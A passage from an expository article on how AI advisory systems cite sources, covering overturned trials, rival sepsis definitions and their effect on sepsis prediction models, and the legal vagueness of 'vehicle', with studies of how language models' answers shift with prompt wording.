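*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* compares how models respond to claims posed neutrally and to the same claims supported by each of ten kinds of faulty argument. Most of these arguments made the models more sceptical, but appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made them more likely to accept the claim.

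A system that repeated the advice about cold milk could trace it to the patient's own note, but the advice would still be false, like the mistaken penicillin allergy in the first section. Tracing advice to a guideline as well would help, because software could report that no guideline statement recommends milk for this kind of bleeding. The software should then flag the advice for a doctor to check instead of deleting it automatically, since guidelines don't cover everything a sensible doctor might recommend.

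### Research that later trials overturned

A source can also be a real study that better research has since contradicted. For years, doctors routinely used stents to open narrowed heart arteries in patients with stable angina (predictable chest pain during exertion). The COURAGE trial and later the ISCHEMIA trial undermined the belief that stents protect these patients from heart attacks and death better than medication does. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* argues that, in the years just after COURAGE, a retrieval system would have found more papers in favour of stents than against them. Similarity search does not check whether a paper's conclusion still stands.

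Suppose 30 older papers support a treatment, three new trials provide evidence against it, and all 33 match the question equally well. A search that returns five of them, effectively at random, will miss all three trials 60% of the time.

The article argues this but doesn't measure how often it happens. The experiment it cites, *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025), used six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as how to use the drug and what its side effects are, with official Australian patient information as the reference answers. For each question, the researchers collected up to 20 research abstracts from different years between 1975 and 2025. A classifier estimated how strongly the abstracts contradicted one another. Five language models then answered from the abstracts most similar to the question, those that contradicted the others most,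 or those that contradicted them least.

Javadi and colleagues conclude that contradictions between very similar abstracts make answers less accurate and less consistent. This supports part of the argument about stents, but the experiment doesn't separate contradictions caused by overturned practice from other disagreements. The classifier scores two abstracts by their most contradictory pair of sentences, and those sentences can conflict because the studies enrolled different patients or used different doses. Besides similarity, the ranking included a score for "temporal diversity", but the published formula simply gives newer abstracts more points. The test therefore already contained a form of the preference for recent work that Sensible Medicine proposes as a remedy.

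Preferring recent papers can let a small new study displace a large, reliable older trial, so Sensible Medicine also recommends that systems weigh each study's design and size. Guideline panels already do this, which is a good reason to trace advice to a guideline statement rather than to individual papers.

Guidelines also go out of date. Vollmer and colleagues took their reference answers from a March 2021 version, so a model that followed later evidence could lose marks. Of ArgEval's four guidelines, one dates from 2014, one from 2018 and two from 2025. The researchers kept only treatments that at least three of the four mention, so they would have dropped any treatment that appears only in the 2025 guidelines. A developer can store the date of each statement and remove the statement from the search once the panel replaces it. After a decisive trial, though, the current statement will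 still contain the old advice until the panel's next revision, and a doctor will see the conflict only if the system also retrieves the trial.

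## Sepsis, a concept with rival definitions

In ordinary language, sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which the body injures its own tissues. A guideline can state exactly how to treat sepsis without settling which patients have it. No test can confirm it, experts have revised its definition twice since 1991, and American hospitals use several definitions side by side. A system that advises treatment because a patient "has sepsis" may therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another.

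### From inflammation to organ dysfunction

Doctors once diagnosed sepsis by finding bacteria that persisted in the blood, as *Organ dysfunction as a new standard for defining sepsis* recounts. A consensus conference in 1991 turned to inflammation instead. It described a systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), which a patient has if at least two of these four signs are present:

- a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C
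- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a low level of carbon dioxide in the blood
- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature cells

A patient with SIRS caused by an infection had sepsis, and one whose organs were also failing had severe sepsis. In 2001 another group of experts lengthened the list of diagnostic signs but kept the basic idea.

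In *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) replaced the inflammation-based definition of sepsis with one based on organ dysfunction. They objected that a fever and a fast pulse may be a healthy response to infection, and that many hospital patients who never develop an infection have systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). They defined sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", where the host is the patient.

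No clinical test measures a dysregulated response, so the group also chose criteria to stand in for it. Under Sepsis-3, an adult has sepsis if doctors suspect or have confirmed an infection and the patient's Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score has risen by at least two points. SOFA scores six systems from 0 to 4 each: breathing, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys.

The group dropped the term "severe sepsis" because all sepsis is severe under the new definition. Singer and colleagues matched their new "sepsis" to R65.20 in the US version of ICD-10, the classification of diseases that hospitals use for billing and statistics. The official label of R65.20 is still "severe sepsis without septic shock", so a program that compares codes with labels, like the one in the section on medical codes, could wrongly flag a correct trace.

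Other definitions remain in use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) explains what each is for. Researchers and model developers mostly use Sepsis-3. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services judge hospitals by the SEP-1 measure, which still requires two SIRS signs, plus organ dysfunction. The CDC counts cases with its Adult Sepsis Event, which requires a blood culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. For children, whose normal heart rate and blood pressure vary with age, an international task force published the Phoenix criteria in 2024. They require a suspected infection and at least two points on a separate score for breathing, circulation, clotting and the nervous system.

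The definitions differ even on what counts as a fever. To approximate SEP-1, *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* counted a fever only above 100.9 °F, or about 38.3 °C. A patient at 38.2 °C therefore has a fever under the 1991 criteria but not under that cutoff.

### The same patients, counted several ways

Dutta and colleagues applied three of these definitions to 198,494 hospital visits by adults in one Massachusetts health system between March and August 2024.

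| | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event | SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 3,881 (2.0%) | 2,366 (1.2%) |
| Patients with sepsis who died in hospital | 14.2% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 1.7 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Visits with sepsis among patients sent home from the emergency department | 374 | 6 | 44 |

(The paper prints 519 deaths for both Sepsis-3 and SEP-1. That number fits 21.9% of the SEP-1 cases but not 14.2% of the Sepsis-3 cases, so one of the Sepsis-3 figures is wrong.)

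Sepsis-3 included about two and a half times as many visits as SEP-1. Judging by the last row, the CDC's count may be lower partly because someone who goes home the same day rarely has several days of antibiotics on the hospital's record.

The older SIRS criteria include far more patients than Sepsis-3 when nothing else is required. Cobussen, Verhave and colleagues (2022), in *The incidence and outcome of AKI in patients with sepsis*, studied 2,065 patients admitted from the emergency departments of three Dutch hospitals who met at least one of three sets of criteria. Of these patients, 2,011 met SIRS, 1,246 met SOFA and only 315 met qSOFA, a quick bedside version that requires two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. These totals imply that between 765 and 819 patients, almost four in ten, had sepsis by SIRS but not by SOFA.

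The SOFA count may even be too high. Sepsis-3 requires a rise in the score, but Cobussen and colleagues assumed that every patient had started from zero. In the SOFA group, 145 patients had chronic kidney disease, which the study defined as a usual creatinine level above 178 µmol/l. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.) That level alone scores two SOFA points, so some of these patients may have met the criteria only because of their chronic kidney disease.

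The count of sepsis cases also changes when they are identified from billing records. *Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria* examined 2,217 suspected infections in older Americans. Of these, 24.4% met the SOFA definition of sepsis and 11.2% met a definition based on Medicare claims.

### One patient and two correct traces

Suppose a 46-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a kidney infection. Her temperature is 38.6 °C, her heart rate is 112, she takes 18 breaths a minute, and her white cell count is 15,000. She has three of the four SIRS signs, so she has sepsis under the 1991 definition.

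Nobody knows of any earlier organ trouble, so her SOFA score before the infection counts as zero. Her score now is 1:

| System | Her result | Points | Next point at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing (oxygen in the blood ÷ share of oxygen in the air she breathes) | 430 | 0 | below 400 |
| Clotting (platelets, thousands per µl) | 220 | 0 | below 150 |
| Liver (bilirubin, mg/dl) | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Circulation (mean arterial pressure, mm Hg) | 82 | 0 | below 70 |
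| Brain (Glasgow Coma Scale) | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| Kidneys (creatinine, mg/dl) | 1.4 | 1 | 2.0 |

She is one point short of sepsis under Sepsis-3.

The hospital requires that patients with sepsis go on its sepsis protocol of a bed, intravenous antibiotics within an hour and repeated blood tests. Patients with a kidney infection but no sepsis go home with antibiotic tablets and return the next day. One system cites the 1991 definition and advises the doctor to start the protocol, while another cites Sepsis-3 and advises against it.

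Both traces pass nearly every test from the first section. The definitions exist, the verdicts match her measurements, and each verdict supports its advice once the hospital's rule is added. If ordinary software calculated the verdicts and applied the rule, both systems also used what they cite. It is harder to say whether the concept is sound. Experts replaced the 1991 definition, which counts against the first system, but the US government still uses SIRS in the measure by which it judges hospitals.

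The problem is that the hospital's rule doesn't define "sepsis". The right definition is the one its writers intended, ideally the same one used in their evidence. Any trial from before 2016 enrolled patients under older criteria. If the one-hour limit rests on such a trial, the evidence concerns patients like this woman, and a system that applies the limit only to Sepsis-3 patients has narrowed the rule without indicating the change.

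Neither trace could justify withholding treatment altogether. Singer and colleagues warn that failure to meet the SOFA or qSOFA criteria should not delay treatment of an infection or any other care the doctor thinks necessary. A system that inferred "no antibiotics" from "not sepsis" would cite the right definition but contradict the paper it comes from.

### Reporting the result under each definition

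A system could instead apply every relevant definition and report where the advice changes. Suppose the woman's level of lactate, which builds up when tissues are under stress, is 2.3 mmol/l. SEP-1 counts a lactate above 2 as organ dysfunction, but SOFA doesn't include lactate.

| Definition | Her result | What it requires | Sepsis? | Start the protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 criteria | 3 signs | 2 signs | Yes | Yes |
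| SEP-1 | 3 signs, lactate 2.3 | 2 signs and organ dysfunction | Yes (severe) | Yes |
| Sepsis-3 | SOFA 1 | A rise of 2 | No | No |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Treatment has just begun | Several days of antibiotics | Not yet known | No advice |

She needs antibiotics under every definition, so the disagreement affects only the protocol. The report could give the doctor more information than either verdict alone by adding that a platelet count below 150 or a mean arterial pressure below 70 would bring her to two points, and by suggesting repeat measurements before she goes home.

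The system should not decide whether a patient has sepsis by counting how many definitions the patient meets. SEP-1 includes the SIRS signs, so its agreement with the 1991 criteria is not independent confirmation. The Adult Sepsis Event can't guide a first decision because some of the evidence it requires doesn't exist yet at that point.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

The woman's case turns on a choice between rival definitions. Three other problems can look similar in a system's output but have different remedies.

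| Source of uncertainty | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival definitions | SIRS includes her and Sepsis-3 doesn't | Name the definition and its purpose |
| A revised definition | A new version of SOFA changes a patient's score | Record the version and recalculate |
| People who apply one definition differently | Two doctors disagree about whether she has an infection | Write clearer rules and measure agreement |
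| Doubt whether the definition picks out a real condition | No test detects a dysregulated response | Do more research on the condition |

A single percentage for "confidence in sepsis" would merge all four. Readers could also easily confuse it with the certainty grade in a guideline, which describes the evidence for a treatment. Vague wording is a separate problem, as the legal concept of a vehicle shows.

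### When a definition is revised

Revising the definition of sepsis can change a hospital's results without changing any patient's care. *Different patient case mix by applying the 2003 SCCM/ESICM/ACCP/ATS/SIS sepsis definitions* classified 742 surgical patients twice, by the 1991 conference's criteria (published in 1992) and by the 2001 group's (published in 2003). Of the 282 patients with an infection, 162 had septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, under the older criteria and 205 under the newer ones. The newer criteria added less severely ill patients to the septic shock group, so its death rate fell from 27% to 22%, although the number of deaths among the 282 patients was still 49.

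Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) updated SOFA itself in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, using data from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. The original score, from the 1990s, did not cover newer drugs and devices that support failing organs. SOFA-2 includes them and changes some of the cut-offs. The researchers also considered adding the gut and the immune system but left them out because they lacked adequate data and suitable measures.

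SOFA-2 predicts death only slightly better than the old score. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient who dies above a randomly chosen one who survives, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* gives the original result as 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the old score. Switching scores may still change how individual patients are classified. According to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis*, the new score is higher than the old one in 11% of patients and lower in some others. Singer and colleagues chose the threshold of two points using the old score. A developer who installs SOFA-2 and keeps that threshold therefore changes which patients are counted as having sepsis, even though the wording of the definition stays the same.

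SOFA-2 also reduces disagreement among its users. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* notes that patients on long-term dialysis now receive a fixed kidney score, which used to vary with local practice. Users can also substitute a fingertip oxygen reading when a patient's arterial oxygen has not been measured.

### When people apply one definition differently

Researchers measure this disagreement with Cohen's kappa, the same measure that showed how well automated judges of citations agree with people. Its formula is:

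Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *Psychometric properties of the German version of the clinician-administered PTSD scale*, clinicians assessed 87 people twice for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

| | Second time: PTSD | Second time: no PTSD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time: PTSD | 55 | 4 | 59 |
| First time: no PTSD | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 62 | 25 | 87 |

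1. The two results agree for 55 + 21 = 76 people, so observed agreement is 76/87, or 0.874.
2. By chance, both results would be "PTSD" in 59/87 × 62/87 = 0.483 of cases and "no PTSD" in 28/87 × 25/87 = 0.092. Chance agreement is therefore 0.576.
3. Kappa is (0.874 − 0.576) ÷ (1 − 0.576), or 0.70.

Some of the 11 people with different results may have become better or worse between the assessments, so not every difference is a mistake.

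The best-known results of this kind come from the field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 manual of mental disorders. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.67 for PTSD but only 0.28 for major depression. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes agreement at that level as "questionable" and reports that it drew criticism.

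Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so a kappa of 0.28 can correspond to agreement on far more than 28% of patients. If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30% of patients, they would agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean they agreed on about 70%. For the other three patients in ten, the diagnosis would depend on which clinician they saw. A system may therefore cite the current DSM-5 entry for depression and quote it correctly, while a second clinician could say that it doesn't apply to the patient. If the system is evaluated against one clinician's diagnoses, some of its apparent errors will be cases on which clinicians disagree.

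Software can settle whether a creatinine of 1.4 scores a point, but the judgement that a patient has an infection is harder to standardise. When applied to records, Singer and colleagues' criteria count an infection as suspected if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics within a set period. A cautious doctor who orders both for most feverish patients will therefore produce more "suspected infections" than a colleague who waits.

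### Whether the definition picks out a real condition

Two clinicians could agree on every patient even if the category they are applying matches no single condition. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses this problem for traits such as anxiety. When no accepted measure of a trait exists, researchers cannot validate a new test just by comparing its results with the right answers. They have to show that the test behaves as their theory of the trait predicts. If a test measures proneness to anxiety, for example, its scores should be higher in patients with an anxiety disorder and should have little to do with social class. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a trait to other traits and to observations.

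Singer and colleagues also had no definitive test, so they judged the sepsis criteria in much the same way. Their theory implies that patients with sepsis die more often than other infected patients. In intensive care, SOFA predicted death better than SIRS, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.64. Outside intensive care, where doctors often first have to decide whether someone has sepsis, the gap was small (0.79 against 0.76).

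Predicting death is limited evidence for the theory. Failing organs are dangerous whatever the cause, so a score that counts them would predict death even if a dysregulated response to infection didn't exist. Stronger evidence would be a treatment that acts on the response and helps patients who meet the criteria but not other severely ill patients.

Another argument against SIRS assumes the theory it is meant to support. In Australia and New Zealand, one in eight intensive-care patients with an infection and new organ failure had fewer than two SIRS signs. Singer and colleagues count these patients as cases that SIRS missed, which is right only if infection with organ failure counts as sepsis. Someone who still accepted the 1991 concept could reply that the patients were gravely ill with something else. Cronbach and Meehl foresaw such disputes. If one psychologist counts only open attacks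 as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggression will convince the first that it doesn't.

A rough measure can still lead to a better one. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer partly because it mostly agreed with what they felt. It then proved more consistent than touch, and nobody now uses touch to correct a thermometer. Singer and colleagues hope that patterns in patients' genes and proteins will one day separate sepsis from similar reactions to injury. If so, researchers would at first test those patterns partly against SOFA, and might later use them to show where SOFA is wrong. That work may take a long time. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers in that field run the tests Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

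### Prediction systems and their labels

Developers must choose a definition of sepsis before training a model to predict it, because the model learns from labelled data on past patients. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of the Early Detection of Sepsis Model from Epic, which makes hospital record software. They describe it as perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care. They trained it on data from their own hospitals, labelled using Sepsis-3, then ran it without showing doctors the results.

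| | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event | SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Flagged visits that had sepsis | 11.4% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Improvement over random flags | 3.9 times | 3.0 times | 5.7 times |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 4.5 hours |

(The third row divides the share of flagged visits with sepsis by the share of all visits with sepsis.)

Dutta and colleagues summarise the model's performance as highest for Sepsis-3. That is true of the share of flags that were correct, which is higher partly because more patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition. The model did best on SEP-1, which it was not trained on, when measured by AUROC or compared with random flags. Timing may explain some of this, because the model had more hours of data before onset under SEP-1, where onset comes latest, and fewer under the Adult Sepsis Event, where it comes earliest.

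A meta-analysis from April 2026, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, found a similar dependence across many models. Models with labels from ICD codes appeared more accurate than models with Sepsis-3 labels. The review attributes this difference to the codes corresponding to a later stage, when clinicians have confirmed the diagnosis, whereas Sepsis-3 requires models to recognise early physical changes, which is harder. It treats the definitions as different targets, so a model with an AUROC of 0.90 on one label is not necessarily better than a model with 0.85 on another.

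*Transforming sepsis management* notes that large patient datasets often lack the measurements that SOFA needs. Some developers use a simplified version, eSOFA, instead. In *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025), a patient meets the eSOFA criteria after a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics and one sign of organ dysfunction, such as a doubling of creatinine. *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026) argues that Sepsis-3 doesn't fully suit patients with serious injuries, and uses a definition specific to them. It also notes that studies apply Sepsis-3 in different ways.

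Most of these labels depend partly on doctors' decisions, so a model can score well by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. When Dutta and colleagues used only predictions from before the first order for cultures or antibiotics, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. With only predictions from before the first lactate order, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although they write that performance before clinical recognition did not get significantly worse. Another measure, which reflects the share of correct flags, rose in the same test, so the remaining patients were probably a different mix, and lost information may not explain the whole drop.

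Because Sepsis-3 depends on doctors' decisions, evaluations of a system already in use could also be misleading. If the system's warning prompts a doctor to take a culture and start antibiotics, the patient meets the "suspected infection" part of the definition. If the patient's organs are failing from another cause, the warning could then count as a correct prediction of sepsis.

### One definition or several

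The strongest argument for fixing one definition concerns audits. A hospital that could choose a definition afterwards might pick the one that made its results look best. The hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study could have reported a sepsis death rate of either 14.2% or 21.9%, depending on the definition. With a fixed definition, an auditor can rerun old cases and expect the same verdicts, and a doctor can more easily learn what a warning means. Giving four verdicts on every patient would also slow down an emergency department.

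A single definition also hides a choice that affects patients. *Sepsis in silico* reports the criticism that Sepsis-3 may recognise sepsis late, after organs have begun to fail. A system that applied only Sepsis-3 would give no sepsis warning for the woman with the kidney infection, and her doctor would not learn that she meets two other definitions. SIRS has the opposite problem, since it also includes many people who would recover with ordinary treatment.

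A system can meet both needs by separating what it records from what it displays. In the record, it applies one named version of one definition to every patient. On the screen, it uses the definition behind the treatment rule and mentions another only when that would change the advice. SIRS and SOFA disagreed about nearly four in ten patients in the Dutch study, but a doctor would need to know about the disagreement only when it affected a decision, such as whether to start a protocol. The record should also include the underlying measurements, because converting a SOFA score of 1 into a SOFA-2 score requires them.

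## The legal concept of a vehicle and its unclear boundary

A sign at a park entrance forbids vehicles. A visitor asks an advisory system whether she may bring in a car, a bicycle or her child's electric toy car. A veterans' group asks whether it may put up a war memorial made from an army truck that still runs. The rule doesn't define "vehicle", so the system has to work out what the word covers, even though it can quote the rule without the citation errors that legal research tools make. With sepsis, by contrast, the system would have to choose between rival definitions.

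### Hart's core and Fuller's truck

The park rule comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) argues that a general word must have standard instances to which it clearly applies, because otherwise people couldn't use it to tell one another what to do. A car is a standard instance of a vehicle. Debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, form what Hart calls a penumbra around the word's core of settled meaning.

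Logic can't settle the debatable cases. It can show that the rule forbids bicycles if they are vehicles, but not whether they are vehicles. Someone has to decide that, and Hart thinks a rational decision depends on the rule's social aims. A trace from "bicycle" to the park rule is therefore missing a premise that can't be looked up.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and fidelity to law* (1958) that interpreters look for the objectives of a whole provision rather than the meanings of its individual words. His example is a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, used as a memorial. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that the truck would plainly count as a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller doubted that it counted as one under a rule banning vehicles from a park. If Fuller is right, a system can't identify even the clear cases from the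 word alone.

Hart could answer that the rule forbids the memorial but ought to have an exception, since his article separates what the law is from what it ought to be. He also insists that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines", since rules couldn't control a court's decisions if every case were open to reconsideration.

The two views lead to different advice. On Hart's view, the veterans need an exemption from the park authority, but on Fuller's they may not need one if a stationary truck doesn't interfere with the rule's purpose. To apply Fuller's view, the system would have to know that purpose, which isn't on the sign.

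### Whether a finer definition would settle the matter

A developer might prefer to avoid this dispute by writing a better definition. The argument has three premises:

1. The bicycle is a hard case because the rule doesn't define "vehicle".
2. A sufficiently detailed definition would settle whether any given object is a vehicle.
3. A rule that settles every case is better than one that leaves some to judgement.

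The conclusion is that the park should keep refining its definition until no unclear cases remain, after which software could apply it.

The first premise is at least partly true. Hart supplies a definition that can be used to test the second. A judge might pick out three features of a standard vehicle: it is normally used on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. Each feature has unclear cases. An amphibious car spends some time on water, and "normally" doesn't specify how much is too much. Some electric bicycles add power only while the rider pedals, so it is debatable whether they propel themselves. The developer could define "normally" as more than half of an object's hours of use, but would then have to define "use".

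Even a definition that fits every existing object may not fit a new one. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this in 1945. In a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, he writes that we can't foresee all the conditions in which people will use a term, so a margin of uncertainty always remains. One of his examples is a gigantic cat. Until such a creature appears, nobody has a reason to decide whether it would be a cat. Vagueness concerns known borderline cases, like the bicycle, while open texture is the possibility that new ones will arise.

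*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't satisfactorily separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters here because a definition can settle a case that nobody foresaw. For example, a rule banning any object heavier than 100 kilograms from a park would apply to machines that nobody has invented yet. The second premise may therefore be close to true for definitions that rely on measurement, apart from details such as whether to weigh a machine with its battery.

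The third premise is the weak one, because a precise rule can give a clear answer that defeats the rule's purpose. Hart points out that his three features would force a judge to count an electric toy car as a vehicle, but not a bicycle or an aeroplane. The weight limit would keep out a heavy electric wheelchair and let in a light, fast motorbike.

That drawback is often worth accepting. A speed limit of 50 km/h forbids driving at 51 on an empty road at noon, which may be safe, and permits 49 in fog, which may not be. But drivers know the limit in advance, a camera can measure their speed, and they can't avoid a penalty by arguing that they were driving sensibly. Similarly, Hart says that in criminal law it may be fairer to give a word the meaning an ordinary person would think of first, even if this defeats other values, though he adds that choosing fairness in this way is itself a social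 policy.

Precise rules work best when they apply to many similar cases, a measurable quantity tracks the rule's purpose well, and mistakes do little harm. Speed, for example, roughly tracks danger. Weight tracks it less well in a park, and memorials are so rare that a formula covering them would gain little. A park could set a precise limit for everyday cases and let a named official grant exemptions.

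### How people apply the rule

If no definition is available, a court may ask how ordinary speakers understand the word. Kruse (2025), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, describes a 2020 survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, in which 2,835 people said whether each of 25 objects was a vehicle. Kruse's chart of the answers appears to run from the most to the least accepted, starting with trucks and cars and ending with crutches. The bicycle and the Second World War truck are next to each other in the middle, and the toy car is a few places lower.

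Tobia also compared people's judgements with dictionary definitions in experiments with 1,327 people, including 98 US judges. The judgements differed systematically from the definitions, and the results were similar at every level of legal expertise. A system that cites a dictionary as evidence of ordinary meaning may therefore cite a definition that neither ordinary people nor judges follow.

Lee and Mouritsen object in *Corpus and Critics* that the survey ignores context. For example, almost anyone would call an ambulance a vehicle, but they may still think it is allowed to enter the park to collect an injured child.

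Other experiments put the question in context. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used stories about four rules, including "no vehicles in the park", and varied whether someone went against the rule's text, its purpose or both. A ban on shoes that is meant to keep a floor clean gives these four cases:

| | Purpose defeated | Purpose respected |
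|---|---|---|
| Text broken | Dirty boots | Brand-new shoes |
| Text respected | Very dirty bare feet | Clean bare feet |

The 115 participants used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that the person had broken the rule. Text and purpose both affected their ratings, which gives Hart and Fuller each some support. Violating the rule's text raised the rating by about three points.

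The balance between text and purpose also depends on how long people have to think. In a 2023 experiment that Nunes and colleagues reanalyse, breaking a rule's text raised the share of people who saw a violation by about 48 percentage points when they had to answer within four seconds, and by 66 when they had to wait 15 seconds. The effect of breaking its purpose fell from 39 points to 24. Those who waited also had to justify their answers in writing, so time alone may not explain the difference, but either way people's answers depended partly on how they were asked.

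### How wording changes a model's answer

Some American judges have begun to ask language models about the ordinary meaning of words. In one case, an insurance policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping", and the dispute was over whether that included a contractor setting a trampoline into the ground. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily means, reasoning that models are trained on a very wide range of everyday text.

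Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea with 138 insurance scenarios. In one, a policy covers damage to a car and its "accessories", and an accident breaks the driver's satellite navigation device. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered each loss, and worded the question in nine ways. Some wordings reversed the order of "yes or no", others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and several added "not".

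Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same answer under all nine wordings. For the base version of the largest Llama model, changing "do you agree that he is covered?" to "do you agree that he is not covered?" shifted the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points.

The figure of 9 in 2,070 understates how consistent the best model was. GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but to at least seven of them in 125. Four wordings produced 67% of the minority answers, and three of those four contain "not", "disagree" or both, which people also find hard to process. Even without these four, the models gave the same answer to all five remaining wordings in only a third of cases.

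Most of the models were small, and companies have since replaced all of them. Purushothama and colleagues report a follow-up by Petersen and others in which GPT-5's answers in reasoning mode were relatively robust to changes in wording but still didn't correlate well with people's.

Irrelevant instructions can also affect a model's answers. Nunes and colleagues ran each model many times, telling it in some runs that it had four seconds to answer and in others that it had to reflect for 15 seconds. Neither instruction changed how long the model took. When someone had broken only the text of a rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a violation in 54% of answers with the four-second instruction and 70% with the 15-second one. GPT-4o's answers did not change significantly.

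This sensitivity lets lawyers try different prompts and show the court only the answer that helps their client. Kruse proposes a tool with a prompt that users can't edit. This would stop the abuse and make results comparable, but a fixed prompt can produce consistently wrong answers. The tool's designer also has to choose whose understanding of the text counts and from what period. *Speaking of Language* (2026) notes that judges may look for the meaning a text has for the public today or the one it had when the law was enacted. Pruss and Allen argue that using language models in this way highlights such discretionary choices, contrary to the hope that it would make judging more objective.

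### How well models match human judgements

Kruse got the closest match to Tobia's survey by having GPT-4o predict the answers of groups of people with specified ages, education and other traits. The predicted and actual results did not differ significantly (p = 0.915). Engel and McAdams had earlier compared an older model with the same survey in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, and their best method gave p = 0.28.

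The test is limited evidence because it compares the 25 predicted percentages with the 25 real ones as two groups, rather than object by object. Swapping the model's figures for cars and crutches would leave the p-value unchanged. Kruse's chart is better evidence, since it shows a close match for nearly every object. However, the survey was public before OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so the model may have memorised the results. Kruse argues that memorisation can't fully explain the match, because Engel and McAdams would then have achieved a closer one. But they used GPT-3.5, so the two results differ in model as well as method.

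Nunes and colleagues addressed memorisation by writing new stories after their first set of models had been trained. Both text and purpose still affected those models' ratings. A second, more recent set reached a median correlation of 0.91 with people's average ratings, with a low of 0.775. Correlations this high are easier to reach than they look, because text and purpose support the same answer in half the cases. If text changed people's ratings by three points and purpose by two, a model that ignored purpose would still correlate with people at 0.83. The finding that purpose affected every model's ratings is therefore more informative than the correlations.

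The insurance scenarios were harder. GPT-4, the best of the 15 models, predicted the majority view of the human participants in 83% of them. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. The researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered", so the 83% is probably optimistic. In one scenario, a sculptor's bathtub cracks while full of paint, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of participants agreed.

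*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It calculates from another researcher's data that three models, including Claude Opus 4.1, were between 19.7 and 24.1 percentage points from the average human answer. A typical person was 21 to 23 points away. A model is thus about as good a guide to the average as one randomly chosen person, but a court can ask more than one person. If individual errors are independent, the average of 30 people would typically be about 4 points off.

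The same paper finds that models agree with one another much more than people do. In the first experiment by Nunes and colleagues, people's ratings of the same case had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.16 points, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus. This is a drawback for a system that has to recognise unclear cases, because asking a model repeatedly, or asking several models, may produce nearly the same answer each time even when people are divided.

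### A trace for an unclear case

The park's system needs another way to find the unclear cases. It could check whether people disagree about the word, using a survey where one exists, and whether the rule's text and purpose point in different directions. The first check would catch the bicycle and the second the memorial. Suppose the park authority has stated that the rule is there to protect people on foot from traffic. The system could then record:

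| Object | Does the word apply? | Position | Reason for the advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Yes | Clear case | Text and purpose agree | Leave it outside |
| Bicycle | People disagree | Edge of the word | A fast bicycle can injure someone on foot | Push it, don't ride it |
| Electric toy car | Doubtful, though it meets Hart's three-part definition | Edge of the word | It is light and moves at walking pace | Allowed with an adult present |
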